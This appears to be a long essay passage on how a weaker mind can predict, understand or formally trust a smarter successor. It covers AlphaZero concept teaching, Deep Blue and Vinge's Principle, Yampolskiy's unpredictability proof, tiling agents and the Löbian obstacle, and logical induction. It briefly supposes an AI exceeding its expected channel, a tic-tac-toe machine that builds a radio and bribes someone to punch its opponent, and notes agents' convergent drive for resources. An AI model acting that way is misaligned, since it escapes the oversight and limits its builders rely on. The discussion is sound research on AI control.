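The philosopher Colin McGinn defended a view close to Lem's in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He called a mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts could never allow it to grasp that property or theory. McGinn regarded minds as biological products with particular strengths and weaknesses. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, and people can grasp things that monkeys cannot, so he saw no reason to think human minds are unlimited.

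McGinn's main example is the link between the brain and consciousness. People learn about consciousness by introspection and about the brain through the senses, and neither method shows them what the other does. He argued that neither method, nor any theory people could build on either, leads to the property that connects the two. He believed that this property exists and is entirely natural, and that a different sort of mind might find it easy to understand.

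Daniel Dennett objected in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that monkeys do not understand the questions whose answers are beyond them, whereas people understand the question about consciousness well enough to argue over it. This weakens the comparison with animals but does not refute McGinn, because a question is often much easier to understand than its answer. Golem makes the same distinction when it tells people that they can ask about other minds in the universe but cannot yet understand the answer.

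McGinn and Deutsch disagree about whether people could ever understand certain things, even with unlimited time and help. A predecessor usually only needs to know whether it could understand its successor in the time available. An idea may be understandable in principle but take more than a lifetime to understand. Someone who reads 40 pages an hour for eight hours every day would read about seven million pages in 60 years. If the shortest complete explanation of a successor's plan ran to 100 million pages, nobody could finish it. Fifteen people could divide it between them, but none of them would have read most of it.

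Lem's figures are another example of this. Golem can, in principle, put thoughts into words up to 400,000 times faster than a person, so a person would need about 46 years without sleep to say what Golem could say in an hour. This kind of gap repeats from stage to stage, even without zones of silence. If each stage thinks ten times as fast as the one before, one hour of the seventh stage's thinking would take the first stage a million hours, or about 114 years. Even if universality is true, distant stages would be unable to understand each other in practice.

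This version of the argument also has a weakness, because an explanation can be far shorter than the work that led to it. Teenagers now learn calculus in a year or two, although it took some of the best mathematicians of the seventeenth century to invent it. Whether a less capable mind can understand its successor's discoveries depends largely on how well they can be compressed, and that probably varies by subject.

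Teaching experiments could help distinguish a shortage of time from cognitive closure. If people keep improving as a more capable system gives them more examples and more time, time was probably the obstacle. If they stop improving while the system's results remain excellent, that would be some evidence of closure, although the system might just teach badly.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

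*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reports a small experiment of this kind with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any human player. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions, with a search through possible moves and replies.

The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), uses M for what machines know and H for what humans know. The goal was to find something in M − H, the part that only machines know, and add it to H.

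They looked for concepts in the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a position. First they took a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and compared it with a worse line that its search had also considered. They then looked for a direction v in the space of activations along which the preferred line always scored at least as high as the worse one:

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

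Here z⁺ₜ stands for the activations at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ for those of the worse line. The term ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v. Keeping it small leaves most of them at zero, so that v represents a single idea as far as possible. For concepts about preventing something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

To be kept, a concept then had to be both teachable and new. It was teachable if another AI system with no prior knowledge of it played the relevant positions better after seeing examples. It was new if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones.

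For each remaining concept, the researchers collected chess positions where the best plan depended on it. In one position, White has strong pieces aimed at a weakened black king, and most players would capture a pawn or piece near the king and press the attack. AlphaZero retreats its queen and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to respond, but only this plan keeps White's advantage.

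Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve a set of puzzles, then studied puzzles along with AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each of the three phases had 12 to 16 puzzles, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
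| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the percentages come from very few puzzles. They are consistent with 12 puzzles per phase for three players and 16 for the fourth, which would mean gains of five, three, two and one puzzles. Comparing scores before and after a lesson also can't show whether the players learned a new concept, got practice with an unfamiliar kind of puzzle, or came to expect that the strange-looking move is usually right. Schut and colleagues include an example in which the learning failed.

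The scores measure agreement with AlphaZero, and a player could agree with a move without understanding the reason for it. The players' comments are better evidence of understanding, since Schut and colleagues report that the grandmasters followed and appreciated AlphaZero's plans.

If the result holds up, people can learn at least some knowledge that only a superhuman system had, and a few examples are enough to begin teaching it. That is evidence against the view that superhuman skill must be incomprehensible. We can't infer how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the filter for teachability had already removed the concepts that were hardest to teach. The method could also miss any concept that does not correspond to a single direction in the network.

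Chess is also an unusually favourable case. The players and AlphaZero share the board, the rules and the aim of the game, all of which people invented. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can also be found in the trained network, even though it trained without human games. A mind with different senses, different aims and its own subjects of research might have far less in common with us. The experiment is therefore very weak evidence about Honest Annie, though it is good evidence about a small gap in ability within a limited domain.

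### Passing explanations down the series

Suppose each stage can understand the next, as the grandmasters partly understood AlphaZero, but not the stages much further on. The tenth could then explain its plans to the ninth, the ninth to the eighth, and so on down to the first.

A chain of teachers, each a little more capable than the last, could work the way a school does. A ten-year-old can follow a good explanation from a sixteen-year-old, who can follow a university student, who can follow a professor. But this doesn't let the child understand the professor's research. For that, the child has to spend years learning what each of the others knows, and by then is no longer a ten-year-old. Such a chain therefore greatly helps a predecessor that has time to learn, but is much less useful to one that has to decide next week.

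A predecessor with less time would have to accept simplified versions, and each simplification can leave out something important. Schut and colleagues found it difficult to describe even their chess concepts without oversimplifying. They describe the plan with the retreating queen as, roughly, manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. A beginner could repeat that description without choosing better moves. The grandmasters learned from positions instead of descriptions, which they could do only because they were already close to AlphaZero's level.

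Lem's Golem says that a higher mind can contain a lower mind's whole picture of the world and communicate through it, but can't convey anything that doesn't fit into that picture. For example, when Golem tells its audience that Annie gets energy by thinking in the right way, the engineers can confirm that Annie runs without electricity, but they still have no idea how thinking could supply the energy.

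The lowest stages would also find it hard to notice mistakes. The eighth stage can compare the ninth's explanation with the ninth's behaviour, but the first stage has only the final version of that explanation. If a stage in between misunderstood something or chose to leave it out, the final version might look as clear and sensible as an accurate one.

In Lem's novel *Solaris*, an ocean that covers an entire planet creates a copy of a scientist's dead wife from his memories. Weissert argues that the scientist can talk to her because her mind is at a level similar to his own, while the ocean stays out of reach. She is a go-between he can easily understand, but he learns almost nothing from her about what the ocean wants.

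## A chess program whose result can be predicted and whose moves cannot

The scientist in *Solaris* does not know what the ocean wants, so he cannot predict even the general outcome of its actions. A chess player facing a stronger opponent has an easier problem, because the rules are fixed and both players want to win. Writers on superhuman minds therefore often use chess to work out what a less capable mind can know about a more capable one.

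Their usual example is Deep Blue, a chess machine that IBM built in the 1990s. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), a paper by the machine's designers, describes how it searched through possible moves and replies and scored positions using about 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king. An early version lost 4–2 to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996, and an improved one beat him 3.5–2.5 in May 1997. None of the three designers could play chess at anything like that level.

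### Vinge's Principle

If one of Deep Blue's designers could have predicted its every move, he could have played those moves against Kasparov himself and been as good as Deep Blue. None of the designers was that good, so none of them could have predicted every move.

*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of ideas about AI, generalises the argument. In domains too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one "without machine aid". The qualification is needed because a second computer running the same program could predict them. Anyone who designs a successor therefore has to approve it without knowing exactly what it will do, a problem Arbital calls Vingean reflection.

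The argument rules out predicting every move, but many of a strong player's moves are easy to guess. If one side captures a queen, the other usually recaptures when it can. Suppose an amateur correctly guesses nine in ten of Deep Blue's moves. If the errors are independent, the chance of guessing all 40 moves in a game is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 per cent. The four or so moves the amateur gets wrong may also be the ones that win the game.

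### Less sure of the moves, more sure of the result

Deep Blue's designers knew that it would play to win, but they could not predict its moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes this state, in which an observer is more sure of the outcome of a capable agent's actions than of the actions themselves.

Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* gives an everyday example. A friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict whether he will turn left or right at the next junction, but you can predict that you will arrive at the airport. You would make the same prediction if he lived on the other side of the city and had to take a different route.

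The essay also describes a hypothetical weak player watching Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster, Mr G. The weak player can predict a move only by guessing the best one in the position, so the prediction is the same whichever of the two is about to play. Believing that Kasparov is better doesn't change these predictions, but it makes the weak player more confident that Kasparov will win.

### RandomBlue

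Arbital separates the two kinds of forecast with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer assigns a probability to each legal move. RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities.

Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and the observer, with no idea which is best, gives each a 5 per cent chance. This forecast is well calibrated, because exactly one of the 20 moves, or 5 per cent of them, will be played. The observer would make the same forecast for RandomBlue's next move, yet should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose badly.

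The difference grows quickly over several turns. Suppose that for ten turns in a row only one of the 20 moves avoids a lost position, and that Deep Blue finds it every time. RandomBlue finds all ten with probability 0.05¹⁰, about one in ten trillion. With a better observer, who assigns the right move a probability of 50 per cent each time, RandomBlue's chance rises to one in 1,024. If the observer could predict Deep Blue perfectly, RandomBlue would play exactly as well as Deep Blue, which is Vinge's Principle again.

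The observer believes that Deep Blue will probably make a good move, without knowing which moves are good. The list of probabilities for its possible moves doesn't include this belief. Someone with unlimited time to calculate could work out which move Deep Blue would choose and where it would lead, so their forecast of the moves would already include the result.

A reader raised an objection in *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of Yudkowsky's essay. Nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, but in 1,000 tosses the number of heads will fall between 469 and 531 about 95 per cent of the time. A coin has no goal, so a process can have unpredictable steps and a predictable total without involving intelligence.

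Another reader gave a good answer in a comment under the original *Belief in Intelligence*. If you know the probability that a pinball bounces left or right at every point, you can calculate that it will reach the bottom, but probabilities for each of Kasparov's moves are not enough to predict the result of his game. You can test for this difference by considering a machine that acts at random according to your forecast. A machine that draws from your forecast of a coin is another coin with the same expected total, but RandomBlue, which draws its moves from your forecast of Deep Blue, plays chess far worse than Deep Blue does.

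### How sure of the result?

Chess players can put a number on this confidence with the Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, which calculates ratings from past results. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If the gap is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)).

The stronger player's expected score is 0.5 with no gap, about 0.76 at a gap of 200 points, 0.91 at 400 and 0.99 at 800. Each extra 400 points multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten. A beginner can use the formula without understanding the moves, and the forecast becomes more certain as the gap grows.

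The formula also shows that Deep Blue's match against Kasparov is a poor example of a predictable result, because Deep Blue's results were predictable only against much weaker players. In 1997 it scored 3.5 out of 6, or 0.58 per game, which implies a rating gap of only about 58 points. Nobody could have been confident about any single game, and six games are too few to measure the gap well. The 1996 version also aimed to win, and it lost its match.

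### When a strange move is probably good

According to Arbital, a surprising move by Deep Blue should make its opponent more worried, while one by RandomBlue should make its opponent more hopeful. Deep Blue plays a move because its search scored that move above all the others. If the opponent thought the move was poor, the search probably found something the opponent missed. RandomBlue's choice of a move is no evidence that the move is good, so a move that looks bad probably is bad.

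For example, suppose a move looks like a blunder, and the observer gives it only a 10 per cent chance of being brilliant. A strong program would play it 90 per cent of the time if it were brilliant and 1 per cent of the time if it were a blunder. After the program plays it, the chance that the move is brilliant becomes

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.91.

If RandomBlue plays the move instead, the chance that it is brilliant stays at 10 per cent. The calculation depends heavily on how often the program malfunctions. If it would play such a blunder 10 per cent of the time, the chance that the move is brilliant is only 50 per cent.

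Kasparov faced this problem in the first game of the 1997 match. Deep Blue was losing when it made a bizarre move, and it lost soon afterwards. According to Boyd, in *Did Kasparov Meet a Superior Intelligence?*, Kasparov puzzled over the move that evening with his own chess computer and decided that it was a sign of very deep calculation. But Campbell told a radio reporter, Foo (2014), in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, that a bug had made the machine play a random move, so for one turn it was something like RandomBlue. According to a book about the machine, quoted in the forum thread *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, the same bug had made a smaller version lose a pawn in a training match. The designers therefore had evidence about its malfunctions that Kasparov lacked.

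Kasparov resigned the second game, and analysts discovered that night that he could have drawn it. Campbell suspected that the strange move had led Kasparov to overestimate the machine. Kasparov's aide, Mig Greengard, told Foo that Kasparov called this ridiculous. Greengard said Kasparov was unsettled by a very strong move in the second game, where he had expected the machine to fall for a trap. In both accounts, Kasparov then assumed Deep Blue would not have left him a way to draw. Deep Blue had left him one, because a player can be stronger overall and still make mistakes.

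Even when a surprising move is good, an observer cannot tell from its quality why the program chose it. According to Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014), Kasparov wrote after the match that the machine had passed up a decisive short-term advantage, "showing a very human sense of danger". A program that compares numerical scores can pass up such an advantage without any sense of danger.

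### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tried to turn Vinge's Principle into a proof about any mind far above ours. The proof in Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, works by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. The person is therefore as smart as the superintelligence.
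4. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

A reader of Arbital objected that someone who worked through Deep Blue's calculations by hand, like the clerk in the argument about universal minds, could predict its moves exactly. This objection also applies to step 3. Campbell and colleagues report an average of 126 million positions a second in searches longer than a minute, so a three-minute search covers about 23 billion. At one position a minute, without sleep, a person would need about 43,000 years to predict a single move. This person would choose the same moves as Deep Blue, but nobody would say they were as good at chess. The proof therefore needs to add the condition that the prediction comes in time to be useful.

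With that condition added, the proof is fairly convincing, but it shows only that each person will mispredict at least one of a superintelligence's decisions, and that decision might be trivial. Yampolskiy accepts that people can still do better than chance with statistics, and claims only that exact and consistent prediction is impossible. He suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a predictor's surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence. RandomBlue is a problem for this rule because its moves surprise the observer a great deal even though it plays badly.

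The proof also assumes that greater intelligence always leads to better decisions. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives tic-tac-toe as a counterexample. A person who knows the basic strategies can always draw, even against a perfect player, so a superintelligence can't beat them. Its exact moves may still be hard to guess because several can be equally good, but this doesn't matter because they lead to the same result. For example, a player can start in any of the nine squares and still draw.

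Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility" does not follow from the proof. Deep Blue's designers could not predict its moves, but they could be sure that a correctly working machine would never move a bishop like a knight, because its move generator listed only legal moves. Similarly, someone could in principle rule out a kind of harm without predicting which harmless action a system will take. This is harder outside chess because nobody has a complete list of harmful actions.

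### Strategies that an observer could not recognise

Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when an observer cannot hold all its possible strategies in mind or sharply predict what it can and cannot do. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a beginner within the game, but easily containable in the wider world, where the beginner knows it won't knock over the board.

An agent can be uncontainable without being smarter than the observer. Yudkowsky points out that a less competent program may surprise people by searching among options they rarely consider. Unpredictability is therefore weak evidence of superior intelligence.

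In the strong form of uncontainability, the agent knows facts the observer doesn't, and uses them in plans the observer would not recognise as good even after seeing them. Yudkowsky imagines someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They would understand running cold river water over nearby surfaces, but they would not understand a drawing of an air conditioner unless somebody explained the physics or switched one on. The example suggests that an observer who can't tell that a plan is good can still tell that it worked, since anyone can feel that a room has become cooler. It also shows that a difference in knowledge alone can create such a gap, because people in the eleventh century had much the same brains as people today.

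Yudkowsky describes a tic-tac-toe machine that turns some of its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander 20,000 dollars to punch its opponent. The opponent understood tic-tac-toe perfectly but wrongly assumed that the machine would act only through moves on the board.

### What the forecast depends on

A passenger going to the airport relies on the driver's good intentions, ability and record, as the patient relied on the surgeon's. The passenger also relies on the driver knowing the city. Elo ratings likewise depend on a record of past games.

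The record also has to come from similar conditions. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares AlphaZero, rated at about 3500, with a grandmaster rated 2500. From an equal start, AlphaZero's expected score is about 0.997. The essay estimates that losing a queen before the first move would reduce AlphaZero's strength to about 1500, which would give the grandmaster the expected score of 0.997. It reports no games to test this, and it extends an estimate for a single pawn to a whole queen. Still, the result does depend on the starting position as well as on skill. One reply to the essay warns against generalising from chess, because superhuman programs may have more room to surprise people in games with more possible strategies, such as go.

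Chess is also a favourable case because usually only the result matters, not how the winner played. Outside chess, the steps taken to reach a result have consequences too. The driver could get his passenger to the airport on time by going through every red light. Yampolskiy observes that there are infinitely many ways to reach any desirable state, and that most of them have bad side effects. Someone who correctly predicts that a successor will cure a disease may still be wrong about what harm it will do in the process.

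The forecast fails most badly when the observer doesn't know the goal. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that a program is playing to win, and a 30 per cent chance that somebody has secretly set it to lose. If it scores 0.91 when playing to win and 0 when playing to lose, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.91, or about 0.64. Improving its score when playing to win to 0.99 raises the expected score to about 0.69, and even a perfect score would raise it only to 0.70, because extra skill doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the goal. Bostrom's track hypothesis, which forecasts a future world from the values that govern it, has the same weakness.

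An observer can try to infer an agent's goal from the results of its past actions. Arbital suggests looking for a short description of those results and predicting more like them. But several goals can fit the same results, as with the surgeon who may care only about her reputation.

### Reading a machine without knowing its purpose

Some weaker predictions are possible even when the goal is unknown. Arbital gives the example of people finding a giant alien machine. If it had metal pipes, they could guess that its builders needed something strong enough to keep its shape. Superconducting cables would suggest that the builders wanted to move electrical power efficiently. People could conclude that something intelligent had designed the machine, and learn something about how it worked, without knowing its purpose.

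Efficient design can arise without a mind. Natural selection produced the heart, an effective pump, without planning. People can also infer a mind from a design only if they recognise it as one. Someone from the eleventh century might see nothing clever about an air conditioner, so an observer who finds no sign of intelligence learns much less than one who does.

The Effective Altruism Forum essay applies similar reasoning to successors that do not exist yet. It argues that a superintelligence acting on the world would need equipment to collect energy from sources such as sunlight, atomic nuclei or the Earth's heat, and a way to move it to where it is needed. The temperatures between which a heat engine worked would also limit its efficiency, even if a superintelligence built it. For example, an engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and releases waste heat at 300 kelvin can turn at most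 half of the heat it takes in into work.

Energy, money, materials and knowledge are useful for many goals, so an agent that pursues almost any large project is likely to want some of them. Arbital calls this idea instrumental convergence. Yampolskiy claims that all sufficiently intelligent agents share these instrumental goals. That is too strong, because a machine that wanted only to switch itself off would have little use for more resources.

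These predictions are about means, so they give little information about whether the goal is good. If a successor began buying power stations, an observer could reasonably infer that it was planning something large, but it would need electricity whether it wanted to run hospitals or make weapons.

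## An agent that must prove its successor trustworthy before building it

An agent that writes its successor's program can choose the successor's goal and read every line of the code, whereas people who found an alien machine could only guess at its purpose. Before switching the successor on, the agent could try to prove that the successor will serve the chosen goal.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what such a proof would need. An agent design "tiles" if agents of that design build only agents of the same design, as one shape of tile can cover a floor. They found that a simple agent that relies on proof cannot approve even a copy of itself.

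### What the agent has to prove

Suppose a robot runs a warehouse, and its goal is that no crate ever falls. The robot reasons in a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules of deduction that includes ordinary arithmetic. It takes an action b only after proving in T that b is safe, meaning that b will not lead to a fallen crate.

The robot wants to hand the warehouse over to a much faster robot that follows the same rule. By Vinge's Principle, it can't list the actions its successor will take, because if it could find all the successor's proofs itself, it would not need a successor.

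The first robot knows that the successor will act only on proofs in T, so it can prove that T contains a proof that each action the successor takes is safe. To approve the handover, it must also prove that each of those actions *is* safe.

The step looks trivial. If somebody showed the robot a finished proof that an action was safe, it would accept the conclusion at once. But nobody has found the successor's proofs yet, so the robot needs a general principle that covers proofs it has never seen. Logicians write □φ for "T proves φ", and the principle is then

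□φ → φ, for every statement φ.

In words, whatever T proves is true. A system with this property is called sound. The *tiling agents* entry on the online forum LessWrong defines an agent in this setting as trusting its successors if it can prove that all their conclusions will be true.

Real machines rarely act on formal proofs, but *Vingean Reflection* (2015), by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, defends formal proof as the best available model of the abstract reasoning that Vingean reflection requires.

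### Löb's theorem

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that a system like T can almost never establish the principle the robot needs. In words, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T already proves φ. In symbols, where T ⊢ φ means that φ is a theorem of T:

if T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If T proves this sentence, then φ." Any system with enough arithmetic contains such sentences. Suppose T proves □φ → φ.

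1. If T proves L, then T proves □L → φ, because L is equivalent to □L → φ.
2. If T proves L, then T also proves □L, because T can check its own proofs.
3. From these two results, if T proves L, then T proves φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so □L → □φ is a theorem.
4. By assumption, □φ → φ is a theorem too. Therefore □L → φ is a theorem.
5. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L. Since T can check that proof, □L is a theorem.
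6. From □L and □L → φ, T proves φ.

For example, let φ be "0 = 1". Then □φ → φ means that T never proves 0 = 1, i.e. that T is consistent. If T proves this, then by Löb's theorem T also proves 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove its own consistency, as Kurt Gödel had shown in 1931.

Let φ be "tipping this shelf over is safe". If T proves that its own safety proofs are always correct, including any proof about the shelf, then T proves that tipping the shelf over is safe. The same argument works for every other action, so a robot that could approve its successor in this general way would also approve any action, however disastrous.

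This is the Löbian obstacle. If T is sound, every action the successor takes will be safe, and a person who trusts T can see that from outside, but the first robot can't reach the same conclusion by reasoning in T.

### Five levels of trust, five handovers

A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound. The original system is T₀, and T₁ is T₀ plus the principle that everything T₀ proves is true. T₂ is T₁ plus the same principle about T₁, and so on up to T₅.

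A robot that reasons in T₅ can approve a successor that reasons in T₄, because T₅ includes the principle that T₄'s proofs are correct. That successor can approve one that reasons in T₃, and so on. After five handovers, a robot that reasons in T₀ is in charge. T₀ includes no principle that any theory's proofs are correct, so this robot can't approve another robot like itself.

A series of ten stages needs nine handovers, so it would have to begin with T₉. The first robot's builders must therefore choose the number of handovers in advance. Each successor may be faster than the one before, but its logic is weaker. For example, the T₁ robot can prove that T₀ is consistent, but its successor cannot.

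Infinitely many levels don't help much. Suppose a robot uses T_ω, a system that includes all of T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. It can approve a successor that uses any of these numbered systems, but a successor that uses Tₙ can approve at most n further handovers.

### Ways round the obstacle, and what they cost

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss a method called parametric polymorphism, which hides the number of remaining levels from the agents. They add a symbol κ to arithmetic that stands for some natural number, but no axiom gives its value. Roughly, if the system proves a statement about κ, and κ is greater than 0, an agent may conclude that the same statement is true of κ − 1:

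□φ(κ) → (κ > 0 → φ(κ − 1)).

Each handover still uses up one level, but every agent can have the same axioms because none of them knows how many levels are left. But the guarantee becomes conditional. A predecessor learns that the goal will be reached *if* κ is large enough, and it can't prove that κ is. People outside the system may be happy to assume so, but then the trust comes from them rather than from the agent.

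In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver added a notion of assertibility, which is weaker than truth. A statement is assertible if a rational agent has adequate grounds for asserting it. Weaver's systems can prove a single general statement that all their theorems are assertible. If builders allow an agent to act whenever it's assertible that the action is safe, the agent can approve a successor that follows the same rule. But the system lacks a general principle that assertible statements are true, so this approval doesn't guarantee that the successor's actions will be safe.

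In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), Seth Ahrenbach examined the logics that philosophers and economists use for knowledge and belief. A common logic of belief includes the rule that an agent never believes a contradiction. If the agent can also form sentences like L about its own beliefs, and knows what it believes, the derivation of Löb's theorem works with "the agent believes φ" in place of □φ. The rule against contradictions has the form "if the agent believes 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", so by Löb's theorem the agent believes 0 = 1. Ahrenbach proposed weaker rules that avoid this. Any such repair has to give up a step in the derivation, and each step looks reasonable on its own.

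In *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), James Payor keeps the logic the same but changes what the agent has to prove. He suggests proving that there will be safety proofs in the future, instead of proving safety directly. In the warehouse, the first robot has to prove □safe(b), meaning that safe(b) is provable, for each action b of its successor, rather than safe(b) itself. This is easy because it knows the successor acts only on proofs. On his website, Payor describes the result as an agent that trusts a copy of itself to make future decisions. He credits an earlier commentator with the idea and expects the method to be brittle.

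Payor's change seems sensible when people already have good reason to trust T. Most mathematicians are confident that ordinary arithmetic is sound, and a warehouse owner who shares their confidence can infer "it will be safe" from "there will be a proof" without the robot's help. The change is less useful when people can't assess T, for example because it contains many guesses about the physical world. If one of T's axioms about friction is wrong, the successor could drop a crate even though the proof of its safety has no errors.

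### The procrastination paradox

An agent that did trust its successors completely would face a new problem, which Yudkowsky described in *The Procrastination Paradox* (2013). Suppose an agent wants somebody to press a button, and any day will do. Each day, the agent in charge can press it or hand over to an identical agent for the next day.

Monday's agent reasons that Tuesday's agent will act only on a proof that its action leads to somebody pressing the button. If proofs are always correct, somebody will press it even if Monday's agent does nothing. Monday's agent can therefore accept leaving the button to Tuesday's agent, and does so. Each later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

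Every agent in this series proves that somebody will press the button. Each proof depends on the next agent's proof, but no agent ever presses the button, so every proof has a false conclusion. A system that allows this reasoning is therefore unsound.

Agents in the descending series do better because they can hand over only a limited number of times, which had seemed to be a defect. An agent that reasons in T₅ can hand over to a successor, and so can the next four agents. The agent that reasons in T₀ can't prove anything about a successor's proofs, so it has to press the button itself.

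A deadline also solves the problem in this example. If someone must press the button by Friday, Friday's agent can't leave the job to Saturday's agent. But a deadline doesn't suit a goal such as keeping every crate on its shelf forever, and builders may not know how long a useful project should take.

An agent that always chooses the option it expects to be better can still end up with nothing. Suppose that pressing the button on day d earns 1 − 1/(d + 1) points, which is 1/2 on the first day, 2/3 on the second and 3/4 on the third. Waiting one more day always earns more if the next agent presses the button. But if every agent assumes that the next one will press it, the button is never pressed and they earn nothing. Any solution to the Löbian obstacle therefore has to let an agent trust its successor enough to hand over to it, without giving it a reason to hand over every time.

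### Probability instead of proof

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Abram Demski has worked on tiling for years. In a reply under *Seeking Collaborators*, his call for research partners, he wrote that he had lost interest in methods built on Löb's theorem. He expects results about probability can be strong enough, and he considers their solutions much less suspicious.

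Ordinary probability theory is a poor model of a predecessor because it assumes a reasoner knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. Such a reasoner would know every move a chess program would make as soon as it knew the program's code. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) removes this assumption. It describes a program that prices mathematical statements like tickets, each worth one dollar if its statement is true. The program must set prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

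For example, nobody has calculated the digit of π in position 10¹⁰⁰. A good price for the statement that it is a 7 is about ten cents. If the prices for all such statements stayed at fifty cents, a trader could keep selling them and get rich.

Garrabrant and colleagues call such a program a logical inductor. It also comes to trust its own future prices. If it knows that a later version of itself will price a statement at 90 cents or more, then, roughly speaking, it will already value the statement at about 90 cents or more. This sort of trust, which the warehouse robot could not have, does not require knowing how the later version will reach its conclusion.

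However, the guarantee applies only in the long run. Demski and colleagues warn that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has not yet done enough computation. Nobody can predict the day on which its trust becomes reliable, and the method is far too slow to run on real problems. *Seeking Collaborators* mentions a limited tiling result for agents based on logical induction.

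Demski and colleagues prove a tiling theorem for agents that follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Such an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for 10 dollars. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you 100 dollars, but only if you would have paid after heads. Once you have seen heads, you gain nothing by paying, but committing to pay before the toss earns you (100 − 10)/2 = 45 dollars on average, so an updateless agent pays.

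An agent that already acts on the commitments it would have made has less reason to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues define trust so that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The two may be the same agent at different times.

In their main theorem, an agent that now faces observation o can either take an ordinary action or modify itself, which fixes its response to one other observation o′. The proof compares the two options in five steps:

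1. Modifying itself is worth exactly as much as taking the outwardly identical ordinary action, if the agent were going to respond to o′ in the fixed way anyway.
2. That is worth no more than the best possible combination of an ordinary action now and a response to o′.
3. The best combination is worth no more than taking the best ordinary action now and leaving the response to o′ to a calculation that searches for the best combination.
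4. The agent's usual rule would choose the same response as that calculation.
5. The agent knows that it follows its usual rule, so it can expect at least as much from its best ordinary action as from modifying itself.

The agent needs to know only how it will decide when it observes o′, not what it will do, so Demski and colleagues are right to call the result Vingean.

Step 4 assumes that the agent's choices are well coordinated, which isn't always true. Demski and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, and forgets the first choice before making the second. It gets 10 dollars for choosing green both times, 5 dollars for red both times and nothing for one of each. If the agent assigns probability q to its other choice being red, it expects 5q dollars from choosing red and 10(1 − q) dollars from choosing green. It will therefore choose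 red whenever q is above two thirds, although green both times would be better. Such an agent could gain by modifying itself.

Step 3 is harder to accept because it requires the agent to expect its future choice to be as valuable as if it had already identified the best one. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and admit that it almost violates Vinge's Principle.

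A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, replaces this assumption with one that allows errors. If the agent misjudges the value of its future choice by at most ε, modifying itself can look better than its best ordinary action by at most ε. The paper then argues that the average error approaches zero as the agent learns over many rounds.

An average error that approaches zero does not rule out serious mistakes. Suppose the agent errs only in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, each time by 1. After a million rounds it has made six errors, so its average error is 0.000006, yet it will never stop making them. This would be acceptable for a machine that sorts parcels, but an agent that can permanently rewrite itself may not get another round after a mistake. Demski and colleagues argue that an agent also can't learn from experience whether a permanent change was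 good, because it never finishes observing the consequences.

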